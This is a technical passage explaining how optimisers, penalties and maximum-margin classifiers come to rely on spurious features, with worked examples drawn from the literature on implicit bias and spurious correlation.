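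|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (1, c)/(1 + c²) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.8 |
| Sum of absolute weights | (1, 0) if c < 1; (0, 1/c) if c > 1 | 1.00 | not determined | 0 | −1 |
| Largest absolute weight | (1, 1)/(1 + c) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The ℓ∞ rule relies least on a large spurious feature but most on a small one, and the ℓ1 rule does the opposite, so none of these rules is always the safest. All three give a flipped example the wrong sign exactly when c is above 1.

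Some common optimisers follow these rules without an explicit penalty. *Coordinate descent* changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. At c = 3, the spurious feature's gradient is always three times the other's, so only its weight changes, and training ends at the ℓ1 solution (0, ⅓). On other data, Gunasekar and colleagues point out, coordinate descent on squared loss can end at a fit whose ℓ1 norm is not the smallest.

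*Adaptive* optimisers, including AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam, divide each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. In the collinear example, this cancels the factor of c, so both weights move equally at every step and end at 1/(1 + c), the ℓ∞ solution. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) shows more generally that if some fitting weight vector has entries of equal size, with signs that match each feature's correlation with the labels, all three optimisers reach it when starting from zero.

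Wilson and colleagues construct data on which this equal treatment fails badly. The first feature equals the label, the next two always equal 1, and each remaining feature is non-zero in only one training example. Positive labels outnumber negative ones. The adaptive methods give the first three features equal weight, so the score of a new example is proportional to y + 2, and they classify every new example as positive. The minimum-norm solution makes no errors on new examples from the same source. Here the spurious features are weakly related to the label across the training set, and equalising the weights gives them more influence than gradient descent would. The effect is similar to that in the c = ½ column of the table.

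### Classifiers and their optimisers

If some weight vector classifies the data perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction determines the classification.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with a small enough step size, the direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. After t steps, the weights are ŵ log t plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, if at all. Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the examples with the smallest margins, which determine ŵ, account for almost all of the gradient late in training.

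Suppose the features are y and cy, where y is the label. Every example then has margin w₁ + cw₂, so ŵ is again (1, c)/(1 + c²) and the credit divides as it did under squared loss.

The starting weights matter less than under squared loss, though their influence fades very slowly. The null-space component still never changes, but the rest of the vector keeps growing. At c = 1, with a step size of 0.1 and a start at (1, −1), the weights after a million steps are about (7.1, 5.1), and the intended feature supplies 58% of the score. After a trillion steps it supplies 54%. This matches the general rate derived by Soudry and colleagues. The distance to the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t for almost all datasets, while the loss shrinks like 1/t.

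Gunasekar and colleagues extend the theorem to *steepest descent*, which takes the step that lowers the loss most for its size, measured in any chosen norm. Gradient descent is the Euclidean version, and coordinate descent is the ℓ1 version. The ℓ∞ version moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient to choose the direction. On the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, each version reaches the largest margin for its norm if the steps are small enough, regardless of the starting weights. There is no equally general theorem for squared loss. With the ℓ4/3 norm, they found that the final fit depended on the step size and was not the smallest in that norm, even with infinitesimal steps.

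Adam matters most in practice because it is the default optimiser for much of deep learning. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024), Zhang, Zou and Cao prove that Adam in linear logistic regression converges to the maximum ℓ∞ margin. With step sizes proportional to t⁻ᵃ for some a below 1, it does so in polynomial time, much faster than gradient descent converges to the maximum Euclidean margin. In the collinear example, switching from gradient descent to Adam would raise the intended feature's share from 0.10 to 0.25 when c = 3, but lower it from 0.80 to 0.67 when c = ½.

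The theorem assumes that every step uses the full dataset and that Adam's *stability constant* is zero. This constant, written ε and typically 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero when gradients are tiny. Earlier work proved that with any positive ε, Adam eventually approaches the Euclidean margin instead. This happens because the gradients become much smaller than ε, so Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number.

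Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that the two results describe different stages of training. If ε is small, Adam first comes close to the maximum ℓ∞ margin. With step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, its updates become ordinary gradient steps after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², but by then the weights are so large that their direction barely changes. Getting substantially closer to the Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, or exponentially if the step size shrinks like 1/t. The ℓ∞ result therefore seems the better guide for most practical purposes. A long enough run would move from the bottom row of the table to the top one, which would lower the intended share at c = 3 and raise it at c = ½. This is consistent with their observation that the late change can either improve or worsen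 generalization.

Batch size can also affect which weight vector training selects. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, show that Adam can lose its ℓ∞ preference when each step uses a single example. On data where all the features of an example have the same magnitude, it instead approaches the weight vector with the largest Euclidean margin. On other data, the norm whose margin it maximises depends on the dataset. Signum, a simpler method that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, keeps the ℓ∞ preference at any batch size if it averages over enough steps. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, study a broader family of methods that normalise each step. Without momentum, they can guarantee success only for full batches. Momentum brings small-batch training close to the full-batch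 margin, and the gap closes as the batch or the amount of momentum grows.

In the two-feature example, every gradient is a multiple of (1, c) whichever examples are in the batch, so Adam moves both weights equally at any batch size. Batch size matters when the examples contain the features in different proportions.

Muon, a newer optimiser for training language models, updates whole matrices of weights. It is designed to replace each gradient matrix with one that has the same principal directions but equal strength along all of them. Earlier work proved that an idealised version approaches the maximum margin in the *spectral norm*, which measures a matrix by its largest strength. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that the practical version, which approximates this replacement and has its own stability constant, approaches the maximum Euclidean margin instead.

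One of their examples amounts to the collinear problem with c = 2, with the features as a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The larger entry contributes 0.8 of the score under the Euclidean solution and two-thirds under the spectral solution, the same share as under the ℓ∞ rule. As with Adam, the Euclidean result depends on gradients becoming tiny relative to the stability constant. For logistic loss, the proof also requires very small steps, below a billionth with Muon's default settings and training examples of length 1. The theorem is therefore a weak guide to which solution Muon selects in a training run of ordinary length.

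### Whether feature scale is arbitrary

All these results depend on c, which depends on the units. If we record the spurious feature in units three times as large, its training values fall from 3 to 1, and gradient descent gives the intended feature half the credit instead of a tenth, even though the inputs carry the same information. Rescaling a feature has the same effect as keeping the original units and measuring the weights with a different norm, one of the quadratic norms that Gunasekar and colleagues analyse. A claim that gradient descent prefers "simple" or "small" solutions therefore has no content until we specify the coordinates.

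The objection can be made stronger. Take c = 1 and replace the two features with

ψ₁ = φ₁ + ½(φ₁ − φ₂) and ψ₂ = φ₂ + ½(φ₁ − φ₂).

In training φ₁ = φ₂, so the new features have the same values as the old ones on every example. Gradient descent from zero gives each new feature a weight of ½, and ½(ψ₁ + ψ₂) = φ₁, which is the designer's objective. If we change both plus signs to minus signs, the same procedure gives φ₂, or "go right". The same algorithm, run on the same training values, can therefore produce either objective, depending on how the features behave on inputs that training never includes.

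Standardising the features to a variance of 1 removes the dependence on units. It sets c to 1, so a single spurious feature gets half the credit. It doesn't help with redundancy, since the intended feature still gets only a tenth of the credit when there are nine standardised copies of the spurious feature. A designer who knew which feature was spurious could scale it down to almost nothing, but could just as easily delete it.

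The best reply to the objection is that a trained network leaves no choice of units, because the optimiser works with whatever numbers the earlier layers pass to the last one. In the collinear example, the minimum-norm score of any new input x can be written without mentioning individual weights:

score(x) = φ(x)·φ(x₀) / ‖φ(x₀)‖²,

where x₀ is a training example with a target of 1. For the flipped example at c = 3, this gives (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. The score depends on how similar the network's representation makes the new input to the training example. Similarity of this kind is measurable, and it stays the same if we rotate the coordinates.

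*A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2019) applies the same reasoning to entire networks in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, where a network is so wide that its weights barely move in training and its output is nearly linear in them. The features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and the architecture and random initial weights determine them. Among the functions that fit the training data, training finds the one closest to the network's initial output, in a norm defined by those features. A non-zero initial output adds to the error, as a non-zero null-space component does in the linear model. Zhang and Xu propose an initialisation that avoids this.

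The reply works less well for networks that learn their features, because the scale can change during training. It also fails for experiments in which the researchers set the scale themselves. Nagarajan and colleagues, for example, attached a "background colour" of +B or −B to a fixed random representation of handwritten digits, so how much a classifier relied on the colour depended partly on their choice of B. Even knowing the input scale is not enough to tell which feature is stronger for a given learner. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained classifiers on images of digits with an added pixel that revealed the label. On digits without the pixel, stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon if the training pixel had been faint, and Muon did better if it had been bright.

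## Regression with strong but imperfect correlation

Even when nearly collinear data determine the weights, a training method can arrive at different ones. Suppose again that two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α, and that the target is φ₁ plus noise unrelated to either feature. The designer's weights are then (1, 0). The spurious feature's covariance with the target is α, so it would be a good predictor on its own.

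With unlimited data, ordinary least squares chooses the weights that reproduce the covariance of each feature with the target:

w₁ + αw₂ = 1

αw₁ + w₂ = α

Subtracting α times the first equation from the second leaves (1 − α²)w₂ = 0, so w₂ = 0 for any α below 1. Once the model includes φ₁, the residual is only noise, which is uncorrelated with φ₂. Least squares therefore gives the spurious feature zero weight even at a correlation of 0.999.

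### The effect of a ridge penalty

*Ridge regression* adds the penalty τ‖w‖² to the average squared loss. Setting the gradient to zero gives the same two equations with τ added to the coefficient of each feature's own weight:

(1 + τ)w₁ + αw₂ = 1

αw₁ + (1 + τ)w₂ = α

The solution is

w₁ = (1 + τ − α²) / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

w₂ = ατ / ((1 + τ)² − α²).

The weight on the spurious feature is now positive for every positive α and τ. Adding and subtracting the two equations shows why:

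w₁ + w₂ = (1 + α)/(1 + α + τ)

w₁ − w₂ = (1 − α)/(1 − α + τ)

Without a penalty, the sum of the weights and the difference between them both equal 1. The penalty barely affects the sum, because the features vary a lot along (1, 1), but it can almost eliminate the difference, because the variance along (1, −1) is only 1 − α. At α = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 halves the difference.

| Penalty τ | Weights at α = 0.9 | At α = 0.99 | At α = 1 |
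|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | not determined |
| 0.01 | (0.95, 0.04) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 0.1 | (0.73, 0.23) | (0.52, 0.43) | (0.48, 0.48) |
| 1 | (0.37, 0.28) | (0.34, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33) |
| 10 | (0.08, 0.07) | (0.08, 0.08) | (0.08, 0.08) |

For any fixed penalty, as α approaches 1, the weights approach an even split, which is close to the minimum-norm solution under exact collinearity. Whether a penalty is small therefore depends on how close α is to 1.

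As τ increases, the spurious weight rises and then falls, peaking at τ = √(1 − α²), where w₁ is exactly ½. For α = 0.9, the peak is 0.31, at τ = 0.44. Beyond the peak, the penalty shrinks the whole output, but the ratio w₂/w₁ keeps rising towards α. A classifier that used only the sign of the output would not benefit from the shrinkage.

Errors in measuring the features have the same effect as a penalty. Independent errors of variance τ add τ to each feature's variance and do not change the covariances, which produces the same two equations. The earlier measurement errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, so their variance was 0.01, as in the second row of the table. This is why they gave weights of about (0.75, 0.25).

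*Whitening* avoids the penalty's preference for some directions over others by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. Standardising each feature separately is not enough, because the correlation remains. Holstege and colleagues show that an ordinary penalty on length penalises each direction in inverse proportion to its variance, and that whitening removes the difference. In the two-feature problem, ridge regression on whitened features gives (1, 0)/(1 + τ), with no weight on the spurious feature, and does not require knowing which feature is spurious. Whitening does not undo measurement error, however. For a classifier fitted to noisy whitened features, Holstege and colleagues derive limiting weights that match the ridge formula above, with the noise variance in place of τ and an adjustment for the spurious feature's scale.

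### Why anyone would use the penalty

On average, least squares puts no weight on the spurious feature, but near-collinearity makes any single fit unreliable, as in the earlier case with α = 0.99, 100 examples and noise of variance 1.

If the sample covariances match the true ones, the penalty that minimizes expected error on new data from the training distribution is exactly τ = 2σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. With σ² = 1 and 100 examples, this is 0.02.

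| Method, with n = 100 | Average spurious weight | Standard error of that weight | Added error, training distribution | Added error, independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0.71 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| Ridge, τ = 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.013 | 0.34 |

"Added error" is the mean squared error beyond the unavoidable noise. The penalty replaces a large random error with a smaller systematic one, and here it helps even when the features become independent. With 10,000 examples, there is almost no reason to use it. The added error under independent features falls to 0.01 for least squares but stays at 0.22 for ridge with τ still at 0.02. The best penalty at this sample size is 0.0002, which leaves a spurious weight of only 0.01.

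The instability of least squares also causes problems in interpretability research, where a *linear probe* is a linear model that estimates a quantity from a neural network's internal activations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for people's birth years to the language model Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts and 4,096 activation dimensions. They then replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and measured how far the model's answer was from the second person's birth decade. The least-squares probe decoded birth years most accurately on the data used to fit it, but its error in the replacement test was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. The best ridge probe roughly halved the error, to 7.1. Stronger penalties increased it again.

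Their explanation starts from the weight a probe gives each principal direction of the activations. This weight is the direction's covariance with the target, divided by the sum of the direction's variance and a penalty term. Without the penalty, a small chance covariance along a direction with very little variance produces a very large weight. Chance cannot fully explain the failure, because a small transformer failed in the same way on a dataset that contained every possible input sequence up to a fixed length.

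Ridge regression suppresses low-variance directions in both problems. This helped in the probes because the network made little use of those directions. But in the two-feature problem, the low-variance direction is φ₁ − φ₂, which contains all the evidence that distinguishes the intended feature from the spurious one.

### Many features at once

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) extends the analysis to inputs made of two blocks of d features each. The target is a weighted sum of the intended block's features, plus noise. The spurious block correlates with the intended block but has no weight in the target. In one example, an image of a boat on blue water, the boat is the intended block and the water is the spurious one.

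The measure C captures how much a model relies on the spurious block. It is the covariance between an image's label and the model's output on a composite that keeps the image's background but replaces its foreground with one from an unrelated image, such as a truck. The new foreground has no relation to the original label, so any covariance must come through the background. For a linear model, C is the inner product of the spurious weights and the spurious features' covariances with the label. In the two-feature problem, it equals αw₂, or 0.20 at α = 0.9 and τ = 0.1.

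A high C limits performance once foreground and background become independent. If outputs and labels have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on composites is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). The bound holds because the labels of the two source images are independent, so an output that correlates strongly with one cannot correlate perfectly with the other. At C = 0.5 the error is at least 0.27.

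Their Proposition 4.1 covers least squares without a penalty, when there is enough data for a unique solution. The fitted weights are the true weights plus a term that depends linearly on the label noise. The noise averages to zero, so C does too. If the number of examples grows faster than the number of features, C is also close to zero in any single fit, with high probability.

Theorem 1 adds a penalty λ and lets the number of examples grow in proportion to the number of features. In this regime, C concentrates around the value that the population ridge solution would give, but with an *effective penalty* τ larger than λ. An implicit equation determines τ:

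1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all 2d features, I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The right-hand side is at most 2d/n, so with more examples than features, τ is at most λ/(1 − 2d/n). With 800 features and 1,000 examples, the effective penalty can be up to five times the nominal one. With 2,000 examples, it can be up to 1.67 times. The same nominal penalty thus acts more strongly when there is less data.

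Two properties of the covariance matrix then control how large C can get. One is the *Schur complement*, Σ_ss − Σ_si Σ_ii⁻¹ Σ_is, where i and s mark the intended and spurious blocks. For Gaussian data it is the covariance of the spurious features given the intended ones. With two features it is 1 − α². If its smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, some linear combination of the spurious features almost equals a linear combination of the intended ones.

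The other property is the largest eigenvalue of the spurious block's covariance, Σ_ss, which Bombari and Mondelli use to define the simplicity of a spurious feature. A background whose pixels change together has most of its variance in a few directions, and a penalty on the length of the weight vector shrinks the weights least along those directions. Their upper bound on C rises with this eigenvalue and falls as the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement grows. For two features, the bound is τα²/(1 − α²), which becomes exact as τ approaches zero.

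In the two-feature formula with α = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, tripling the spurious feature's scale raises its average contribution per unit of standardised input from 0.23 to 0.30 and lowers the intended weight from 0.73 to 0.67. This effect is much smaller than under exact collinearity, where tripling the scale cut the intended share from a half to a tenth.

### Test loss and spurious reliance

Developers usually choose a penalty by *validation*, trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this favours some reliance on the spurious block. Suppose there are enough examples, and the intended features are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1. As λ rises from zero, the test loss on the training distribution falls at first but eventually increases. C also rises from zero, and is still rising at the λ that minimises the test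 loss. The penalty chosen by validation therefore gives a positive C.

The proof requires a lot of data when the correlation is strong. If every intended feature had a spurious partner at α = 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ would be 0.01, and the theorem's condition would require at least 400 examples per feature. The effect seems to occur with far fewer. In the two-feature calculation, the best penalty is 2σ²/n, and reliance on the spurious feature peaks at a penalty of √(1 − α²) = 0.14. With noise of variance 1, 15 examples are enough to bring the best penalty below 0.14.

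The penalty that validation picks in the same two-feature calculation, 2σ²/n, also minimises the expected error when the features are independent. C measures only the systematic part of the reliance, and a smaller penalty would have reduced that part but increased the random error. This result depends on the true weights lying equally along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so it will not hold for features of unequal scale. But it does mean that more data, especially decoupled examples, is often a better remedy than a weaker penalty.

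The predicted pattern appeared in experiments on synthetic Gaussian data with 800 features and on Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten zeros and ones in which most zeros are blue and most ones are red. Bombari and Mondelli trained on 1,000 and 2,000 examples. Around λ = 0.1, the test loss was still falling while C was rising. C kept rising until λ was about 1 on the Gaussian data and about 10 on Color-MNIST, then fell towards zero as the penalty shrank the output.

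One experiment tested the effect of simplicity on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with λ fixed at 1. Partly whitening the backgrounds spread their variance over more directions, which lowered the largest eigenvalue's share within a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.1. As that share fell, C fell and the test loss on the original distribution rose. In the Gaussian data, too, simpler or more strongly correlated spurious features gave a higher C and a lower test loss. A developer who looked only at the test loss would therefore mistake greater spurious reliance for an improvement.

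### A penalty nobody chose

Setting λ = 0 makes C vanish in linear regression, but not in neural networks. Bombari and Mondelli trained a network with one hidden layer of 300 units on Color-MNIST and on the boats and trucks, and C remained well above zero with almost no penalty.

They explain the difference with a *random features* model. It passes the input through p fixed random weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to each, and trains only the final layer. Their Theorem 2 proves that a sufficiently wide model of this kind makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression on the original inputs with the penalty

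λ̃ = 2dμ̃²/(μ₁²n) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p).

The constants μ₁² and μ̃² measure the strength of the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. The first term stays positive when λ is zero.

This hidden penalty comes from how the model measures similarity between training examples. The linear part of the activation reproduces the ordinary inner product of the inputs. In high dimensions, the nonlinear part adds almost nothing to the similarity between two different examples, but it adds a constant to each example's similarity with itself, just as a ridge penalty does. In effect, the nonlinear part fits whatever the linear part leaves unexplained in each training example and has little effect on predictions for new inputs.

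A comparison of two models supports the theorem. Both had the same 20,000 random features and differed only in their activation. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, tanh produces a hidden penalty of about 0.05, and C was clearly positive without any explicit penalty. A nearly linear activation produces a hidden penalty of about 0.005, and C was close to zero.

The equivalence holds for individual predictions, including predictions on inputs from a different distribution, so it applies to the boat-and-truck composites. Earlier equivalence results covered only training and test error. But the theorem assumes that the activation function is odd, which excludes the ReLU used in the network experiment, and that the random features stay fixed. The theorem therefore offers a plausible mechanism for networks that learn their features, but it doesn't guarantee that the equivalence holds for them.

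### Removing the spurious feature

Deleting a feature that the designer knows is spurious can reduce accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab describes two familiar reasons. The intended features may be too noisy to predict well on their own, or the deletion may damage them. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) found a third reason that applies even when neither of these does.

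Their setup has more features than training examples, and no noise. The intended features z determine the target exactly and also determine the spurious feature s. The models with and without s both use the minimum-norm solution.

Suppose the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The single training example has z = (1, 0, 0), so s = 1 and the target is 2. Without s, the shortest fitting vector is (2, 0, 0), with a squared length of 4. If s is available, splitting the weight equally between z₁ and s fits the example with a squared length of only 2. The prediction is then z₁ + s, and writing out s in terms of z gives

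z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The model learned weights on z₂ and z₃, neither of which varied in training. One of these weights is exactly right and the other has the wrong sign.

| New input z | True target | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Deleting s therefore hurts on inputs where z₂ varies and helps on inputs where z₃ varies. (The paper's prose reverses these two cases, but its numbers give this result.) In general, keeping s helps when s relates to the target in a similar way along the directions seen in training and the unseen ones. Khani and Liang prove that even if the data are balanced so that s and the target are independent in both training and testing, deleting s can help or hurt, depending on the other features.

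When there are several spurious features, deleting one can increase the model's reliance on another. In a second example, the minimum-norm solution gave two spurious features a weight of ⅔ each. Deleting one raised the other's weight to 1 and moved the implied weight on an unseen feature from −2 to −3, further from its true weight of 2.

Khani and Liang found similar effects in small neural networks. On the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs, a network predicted whether someone was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature recorded whether they were wearing earrings. People wearing earrings were almost five times as likely to be wearing lipstick as not. With 1,000 labelled examples, deleting the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy changed far more for some groups, rising from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick and falling from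 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both.

This is a weak argument for keeping the feature, because the benefit depends on s keeping the same relation to z after training, and a designer cannot assume this of a spurious feature. When Khani and Liang tested the full network with the earrings feature set to its worst value for each photograph, accuracy dropped to 66.7%, while the network without that feature stayed at 82.5%.

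Unlabelled data can recover most of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the full network to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without the earrings feature on both the real and the generated labels. It reached 83.2% accuracy overall and kept 58.7% on people with earrings but no lipstick. In the linear theory, this procedure exactly reproduces the full model's predictions by moving the weight on s onto the intended features that determine s. The new model's predictions no longer change when s alone changes, but it keeps any wrong weights from the full model, such as the −2 on z₃. Only labelled examples in which z₃ varies can correct that weight.

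## Why maximum-margin classifiers use a feature they do not need

With enough decoupled examples and a small enough penalty, linear regression stops relying on the spurious feature. The maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches on separable data, can keep relying on it even when the intended feature predicts every label, the data contain no noise and training uses no penalty.

Nagarajan and colleagues started from two earlier explanations of why classifiers use spurious features. In the first, the intended feature predicts the label imperfectly, so the most accurate classifier also uses the spurious one. In the second, both features predict the label perfectly, but training favours the spurious one because it is simpler. Neither explains why classifiers rely on the background in the cow-and-camel pictures, where the animal's shape determines every label and a minority of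 the backgrounds do not match the label.

The same failure occurred with a linear classifier on Binary-MNIST, the task of separating handwritten digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. Each image was represented by 50,000 random features, enough to make the two classes linearly separable, plus one added number, +100 or −100, about a tenth as large as the random features taken together. The sign of this number matched the label in a share p of the training images and in none of the test images. A classifier that gave the added number no weight would have been unaffected, but the maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as p rose from 0.5 to 1. A two-class version of the CIFAR-10 photographs gave similar results.

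### Tasks that should be easy

To isolate the cause, Nagarajan and colleagues excluded every other reason they could find for a classifier to fail. They defined the intended features as those used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across a family of possible test distributions. They called a task "easy to learn" if it met five constraints.

| Constraint | What can go wrong without it |
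|---|---|
| 1. The intended features determine the label | The spurious feature adds real information, so the most accurate classifier uses it |
| 2. The intended features have the same distribution in training and testing | Test examples fall near the true boundary, where training had none |
| 3. Given the label, the intended and spurious features are independent | A relation between the two features separates the classes more widely than the intended feature does |
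| 4. In training, the spurious feature is a single number equal to +c or −c | Many weak spurious features add up to a perfect predictor |
| 5. The input lists the intended and spurious features separately | A measurement that mixes the two predicts the label perfectly and brings the spurious feature with it |

For the first constraint, suppose each feature equals the label plus independent Gaussian noise. The most accurate classifier on the training distribution weights each feature by the inverse of its noise variance. (The paper uses the inverse of the standard deviation, but the likelihood ratio gives the inverse of the variance.) With variances of 1 for the intended feature and 4 for the spurious one, the spurious feature gets a fifth of the total weight. That share goes to zero as the noise in the intended feature goes to zero.

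A classifier can fail without the second constraint even if there is no spurious feature. If the true boundary is at −0.5 and the training examples are at ±2 and ±3, the maximum-margin boundary is at 0. The classifier then mislabels positive test examples at −0.4.

The third constraint excludes cases like this one. The positive examples are (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), with the intended feature first, and the negative examples are the same points with both signs flipped. The sign of the intended feature always gives the label. If the two points in each class are equally common, the spurious feature alone carries no information about the label. The maximum-margin weights are still (1, 1), because the two features sum to 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative example. Khani and Liang's examples, in which the intended features determine the spurious one, also break this constraint.

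Without the fourth constraint, weak correlations can accumulate. Suppose that 10,000 spurious features each match the label independently with probability 0.6. Their sum almost certainly has the right sign on every training example, and a bound in the paper implies that the vector of spurious weights is at least roughly ten times as long as the intended weight. In an experiment on Binary-MNIST, Nagarajan and colleagues added a second channel of faint pixels, each matching the label with probability 0.55 in one training environment and 0.60 in the other. When all of these pixels disagreed with the label at test time, the network's accuracy dropped to zero.

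The fifth constraint concerns inputs such as (φ₁, φ₁ + φ₂), where φ₁ is the label and φ₂ is ±0.5. Both entries always have the right sign, so the maximum-margin classifier uses both, with weights (0.8, 0.4). Its score is 1.2φ₁ + 0.4φ₂, however weakly φ₂ correlates with the label. The prediction could reverse if φ₂ grew to more than six times its training size. Nagarajan and colleagues built an image version by drawing the same line in the last colour channel of every CIFAR-10 picture and brightening it at test time. Accuracy fell by at least 27 percentage points, to 57.6% ± 19.5. When they blanked out the rest of that channel, so the line no longer overlapped with a copy of the picture, changing the brightness did not reduce accuracy.

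### Four points

The simplest version of the cow-and-camel task, with a shape feature of y and a background feature of ±c, meets all five constraints. It contains only four distinct points, one for each combination of animal and background. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that satisfies

w₁ + cw₂ ≥ 1 (majority)

w₁ − cw₂ ≥ 1 (minority).

Adding the two inequalities gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is (1, 0), with no weight on the spurious feature.

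The share p doesn't appear in this calculation because the maximum-margin classifier depends on which points are in the data, not on how often they occur. With even one minority example, the solution is (1, 0), whether p is 0.5 or 0.999999. It jumps to the collinear solution, (1, c)/(1 + c²), only at p = 1, when the minority inequality disappears.

The four points therefore have the correlation that supposedly causes the failure, but the maximum-margin classifier does not fail on them. (Gradient descent does fail on them if it is stopped after a finite time, but for a separate reason.) Real data must have some further property that the four points lack.

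### Geometric skew

In the four-point dataset, every example is equally easy to classify from the intended feature. Some real images lie much closer to the boundary than others. To measure the effect of this variation, Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to the intended features alone, using training sets of 100 to 6,400 images. On both Binary-MNIST and two-class CIFAR-10, the length of the weight vector grew with the number of images. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is 1 divided by this length, so the gap between the classes shrank.

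The length can never fall, because each new example adds an inequality. But it need not rise, and on the four-point dataset it stays at 1 however many examples are added. How much it grows is an empirical property of the images, which the theory takes as given. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they do not derive this.

Let N_all be the length of the shortest weight vector that uses only the intended features and gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Let N_min be the corresponding length for the minority group alone. The minority group is small, so N_min can be much less than N_all. This gap is called a *geometric skew*.

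It makes a shortcut worthwhile. With c = 1, a spurious weight of 1 gives every majority example a margin of 1 without any help from the intended features. It also lowers the margin of every minority example by 1, so the intended features must supply 2 there, which takes a length of about 2N_min. The total length is √(1 + 4N_min²). When N_min is small compared with N_all, this is shorter than N_all, the length needed without the spurious feature. (The proof also requires that the intended part not push any majority example to the wrong side, which made little difference to the lengths measured on images.)

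### A worked example

Suppose that, after multiplying by the label, majority examples have an intended value of 0.5 and a spurious value of 1, while minority examples have values of 2 and −1. The intended feature alone could classify every example correctly, but a margin of 1 would require a weight of 2 for the majority examples and only 0.5 for the minority examples. Using the spurious feature as well allows weights of (1, 1), which have a length of 1.41 instead of 2.

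The maximum-margin classifier improves on this by making both groups meet the requirement exactly:

0.5w₁ + w₂ = 1

2w₁ − w₂ = 1

The solution is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. It puts the nearest training example twice as far from the boundary as (2, 0) does.

| Example, multiplied by its label | In the training data? | Margin under (2, 0) | Margin under (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, majority (0.5, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
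| Easy, minority (2, −1) | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| Easy, majority (2, 1) | Makes no difference | 4 | 2.2 |
| Hard, minority (0.5, −1) | No | 1 | −0.2 |

A hard example with a flipped spurious feature has a margin of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong. It gets the other three kinds of example right, so they do not reveal the problem.

The third constraint applies to the distribution, and a small sample can depart from it, as the training data in the example do by pairing hard examples with one background and easy examples with the other. Suppose that 1% of animals are hard to recognise, whatever the background, and that 10 of 1,000 training pictures are in the minority group. The 990 majority pictures almost certainly include some hard ones, but there is a 90% chance that the 10 minority pictures include none. With 100 minority pictures the chance falls to 37%, and with 1,000 it is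 0.004%. A single hard minority example changes the maximum-margin weights to (2, 0).

With only two levels of difficulty, enough data would therefore fix the problem at any p below 1. But if difficulty has a long tail, the larger group keeps producing harder examples than the smaller one. For a Gaussian variable, the lowest of 10 draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 990 is about 3.2 below. With a hundred times as many draws in each group, the difference between the two lowest values is still 1.1 standard deviations. For a uniform variable, which has a fixed lower limit, the same increase reduces the difference from 0.3 standard deviations to 0.003.

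*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) studies the same effect using extreme value theory, the mathematics of such minimums and maximums. With Gaussian data, unequal group sizes skew the maximum-margin classifier, and discarding examples until the sizes match corrects the skew. With uniform data, discarding examples makes no difference.

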